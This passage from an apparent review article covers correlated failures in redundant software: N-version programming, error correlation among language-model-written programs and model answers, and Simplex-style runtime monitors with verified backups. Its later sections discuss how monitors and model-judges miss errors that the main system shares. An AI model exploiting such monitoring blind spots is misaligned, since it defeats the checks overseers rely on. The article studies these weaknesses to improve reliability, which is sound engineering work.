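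*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because a voter compares only outputs. Different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The paper adds that Knight and Leveson's programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Its groups of three failed on 0.02 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.6 per cent for single programs.

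Later work gave the critics some support. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, describe an experiment in which better training, a stable specification and cleaner procedures greatly reduced the number of joint failures. But Knight and Leveson's claim was narrower than the attacks on it suggest. They said that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming independence, not that the technique is useless. Their data show that voting works and that such a calculation would have been wrong by a factor of about 40.

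### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Separate teams can fail together even if they share no misunderstanding and never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that this happens whenever some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams working separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

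probability that both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts, and the variance is positive unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose one input in 50 is so hard that half of all programs fail on it, and that no program fails on the others. Each program then fails on 1 per cent of inputs on average. Two programs both fail on 0.5 per cent of inputs, which is 50 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs is wrong on half of the hard inputs, so it fails on 1 per cent of all inputs, the same as a single program.

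Littlewood and Miller extended the result to programs from two different development processes, A and B:

probability that both fail = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both processes. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails less often than independence predicts. This is a reason to look for a second system with different weaknesses, even if it is no more accurate than the first.

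### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with 23 models, each of which wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further inputs, two or more of those 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently.

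Voting again reduced failures on average, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. A developer could have achieved much the same by testing the programs more thoroughly and discarding the worst one.

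The limit of 419 comes from a fault that many of the programs shared. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them. Changing the language or the model often did not remove the mistake. The numbers are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs containing it. If 18 did, about 31 per cent of groups would have at least two members with the mistake, which is almost exactly the share of groups that failed at all.

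*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then counted a program as correct if it passed every remaining test for its problem. On average, 88% of single programs were correct. Majority voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five.

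They compared the gain with what independent failures would have given. If program i fails F_i of T tests, its failure probability on each test is F_i/T. Combining these probabilities as in the three-system formula gives P_maj, the chance that a majority passes one test. The group has to pass all T tests, so

reliability under independence = (P_maj)ᵀ

Suppose three programs each fail two of 20 tests, so none passes all 20 alone. If each program failed each test independently with probability 0.1, a majority would pass any one test with probability 0.972, and all 20 with probability 0.57. If all three fail the same two tests, voting doesn't help.

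Across all the groups of five, the actual gain was 0.44 times the gain expected if the programs failed independently, which implies that independent programs would have reached a reliability of about 0.95. This baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from tests that are hard for all the programs. A developer who relies on the vote still gets only the smaller gain.

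Using different models mattered most. Groups of five programs written by the same model achieved 0.24 of the independent gain, compared with 0.44 for groups that mixed models. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. But the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 its better model scored alone. The study did not include the largest models, so its reliability figures are probably out of date, but the advice to test the best single model first should still apply.

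Pairing a model-written program with a human-written one gave better results. Almeida and colleagues used contest entries that people had written before language models existed, and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. In one task, when single programs failed on average once in 100,000 test cases, pairs of human programs failed 212 times less often, pairs of model-written programs 119 times, and mixed pairs 407 times. In another task, some mixed pairs failed less often than they would have if the two programs' failures were independent, because cases that were hard for people were easy for the models.

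These results are encouraging, but they assume a perfect way to decide which program is right when two disagree. A 407-fold improvement is also far below the 100,000-fold improvement that two independently failing programs would give at that failure rate.

### Asking several models the same question

Models that answer questions directly also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

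Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a well-written wrong option tempts people too. But models from the same company agreed more often than others. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs. Replacing two mediocre models with two excellent ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that both models make.

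The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on ρ, the average correlation between its members' errors:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their nine votes were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. People also disagree on many of the items, so the errors are partly matters of opinion.

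A benchmark of Colombian law gives a clearer case, because each question has one right answer out of four. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 such questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of them, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right.

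Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is a little too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75 per cent, so the vote scored ten points higher than a model picked at random would on average, and it would have ranked fifth among them. Voting is useful to someone who can't tell which model is best, though a developer can usually find that out with a few hundred test questions.

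Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers and the errors scatter among them. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that the right answer can then win with fewer than half the votes. If five of 12 models correctly calculate that a bridge needs 42 bolts and the other seven give seven different numbers, 42 wins. If the models had only four options to choose from and the other seven all picked the same tempting wrong one, the right answer would lose.

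A group of systems can also raise an alarm instead of choosing an answer. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if the programs disagree. Suppose each program is independently wrong on 1 per cent of inputs. At least one is then wrong on about 2 per cent, but both are wrong on only 0.01 per cent, so almost every error stops the trains instead of sending them the wrong way. The method needs an output, like the red light, that is safe whichever program is right, and it misses any mistake that both programs make.

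### A simpler system that takes over

The voting results suggest that the second system should be as different from the first as possible. The nuclear industry reached the same view through experience with digital controls. According to *GURU* (2026), the industry's main concern about common-cause failures is a software fault present in every identical copy, and its established defence is to use different designs.

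The *Simplex architecture* takes this further by making the second system responsible only for safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a learned controller that normally steers while a monitor watches the state of the vehicle or machine. If danger approaches, a switch hands control to a simple backup, which may be slow and clumsy but whose behaviour engineers have verified in advance.

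The switch must happen while the backup can still succeed. A car moving at speed v, with a reaction delay t and braking at a rate a, needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, this is 50 metres. A monitor that waits until an obstacle is 30 metres away has left it too late. On a wet road that halves the braking, the distance is 90 metres, so the monitor also has to know that the road is wet.

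One attraction of this design is that engineers can retrain the learned controller without redoing the safety argument, which rests on the monitor and backup. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions needed for this. In general, the argument could fail if engineers have measured how often the monitor misses danger only in situations that the old controller got into, because a new controller may get into others.

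The backup also needs its own information. If both controllers depend on a camera obscured by fog, the verified one will drive into whatever the camera fails to detect. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the failures that two systems share. Adding radar helps because it works fairly well in fog, but the car still needs a rule for when the radar and camera disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 1 per cent of obstacles and reports a false obstacle in 1 per cent of clear scenes, independently. A car that brakes when either sensor reports something misses only 0.01 per cent of obstacles but brakes unnecessarily in about 2 per cent of clear scenes. If it brakes only when both report something, it brakes unnecessarily in only 0.01 per cent of clear scenes but misses about 2 per cent of obstacles, nearly twice as many as with one sensor.

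**A rule-based checker** blocks any output that breaks a fixed rule, but doesn't take over the task. It helps only with errors that the rule covers. For the assistant that sometimes swaps two lines of an invoice, a checker could compare the total with the sum in euros multiplied by the exchange rate. This would catch a missing digit but not a swap, which leaves the total unchanged. Checking every line this way would catch both.

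A checker's usefulness depends on how often it catches the errors that the main system actually makes. A checker that catches 99 per cent of random errors is of little use if the system's usual error is among the other 1 per cent. This is a particular risk when one language model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, especially ones from their own company, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have made the same mistake.

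### Stopping a car and stopping an assistant

A safe fallback is fairly easy to define for a car because a few measurable quantities, such as speed and distance, determine most of the danger, and engineers can use physics to predict what braking will do. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing checks cover things like collision risk, road boundaries and whether the fallback manoeuvre is possible, but not whether the trip can still succeed. A car that stops without hitting anything can still do harm, as when a stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, but engineers can specify a safe stop and test whether the car achieves it.

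An open-ended assistant has no equivalent of stopping distance. Whether a sentence about a drug is dangerous depends on the patient, and whether a command is destructive may depend on a folder's contents and what the user meant. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt methods like Simplex to agents, because their failures come from faulty reasoning or broken procedures rather than from a part that stops working.

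Researchers have started to build partial versions of a verified backup. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes an action for an industrial plant and a separate set of rules determines whether the action is admissible, but this is a benchmark and lacks a verified backup's formal guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that checks agents' changes to cloud systems before they are made. The gate can guarantee that the approval procedure is followed, but its assessment of what a change means is only probabilistic.

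Doing nothing is the obvious fallback for an assistant and is easy to implement, but a refusal can hurt someone who urgently needs the answer. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may also leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Halting is much safer if the agent works in reversible steps, with backups that cover each one. The assistant can also pass the case to a person, if someone is free to take it.

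Dissimilar backups are easier to find for narrower tasks. An ordinary program that multiplies each line by the exchange rate could back up an assistant that only converts invoices from one currency to another, although a company with such a program might not need the assistant.
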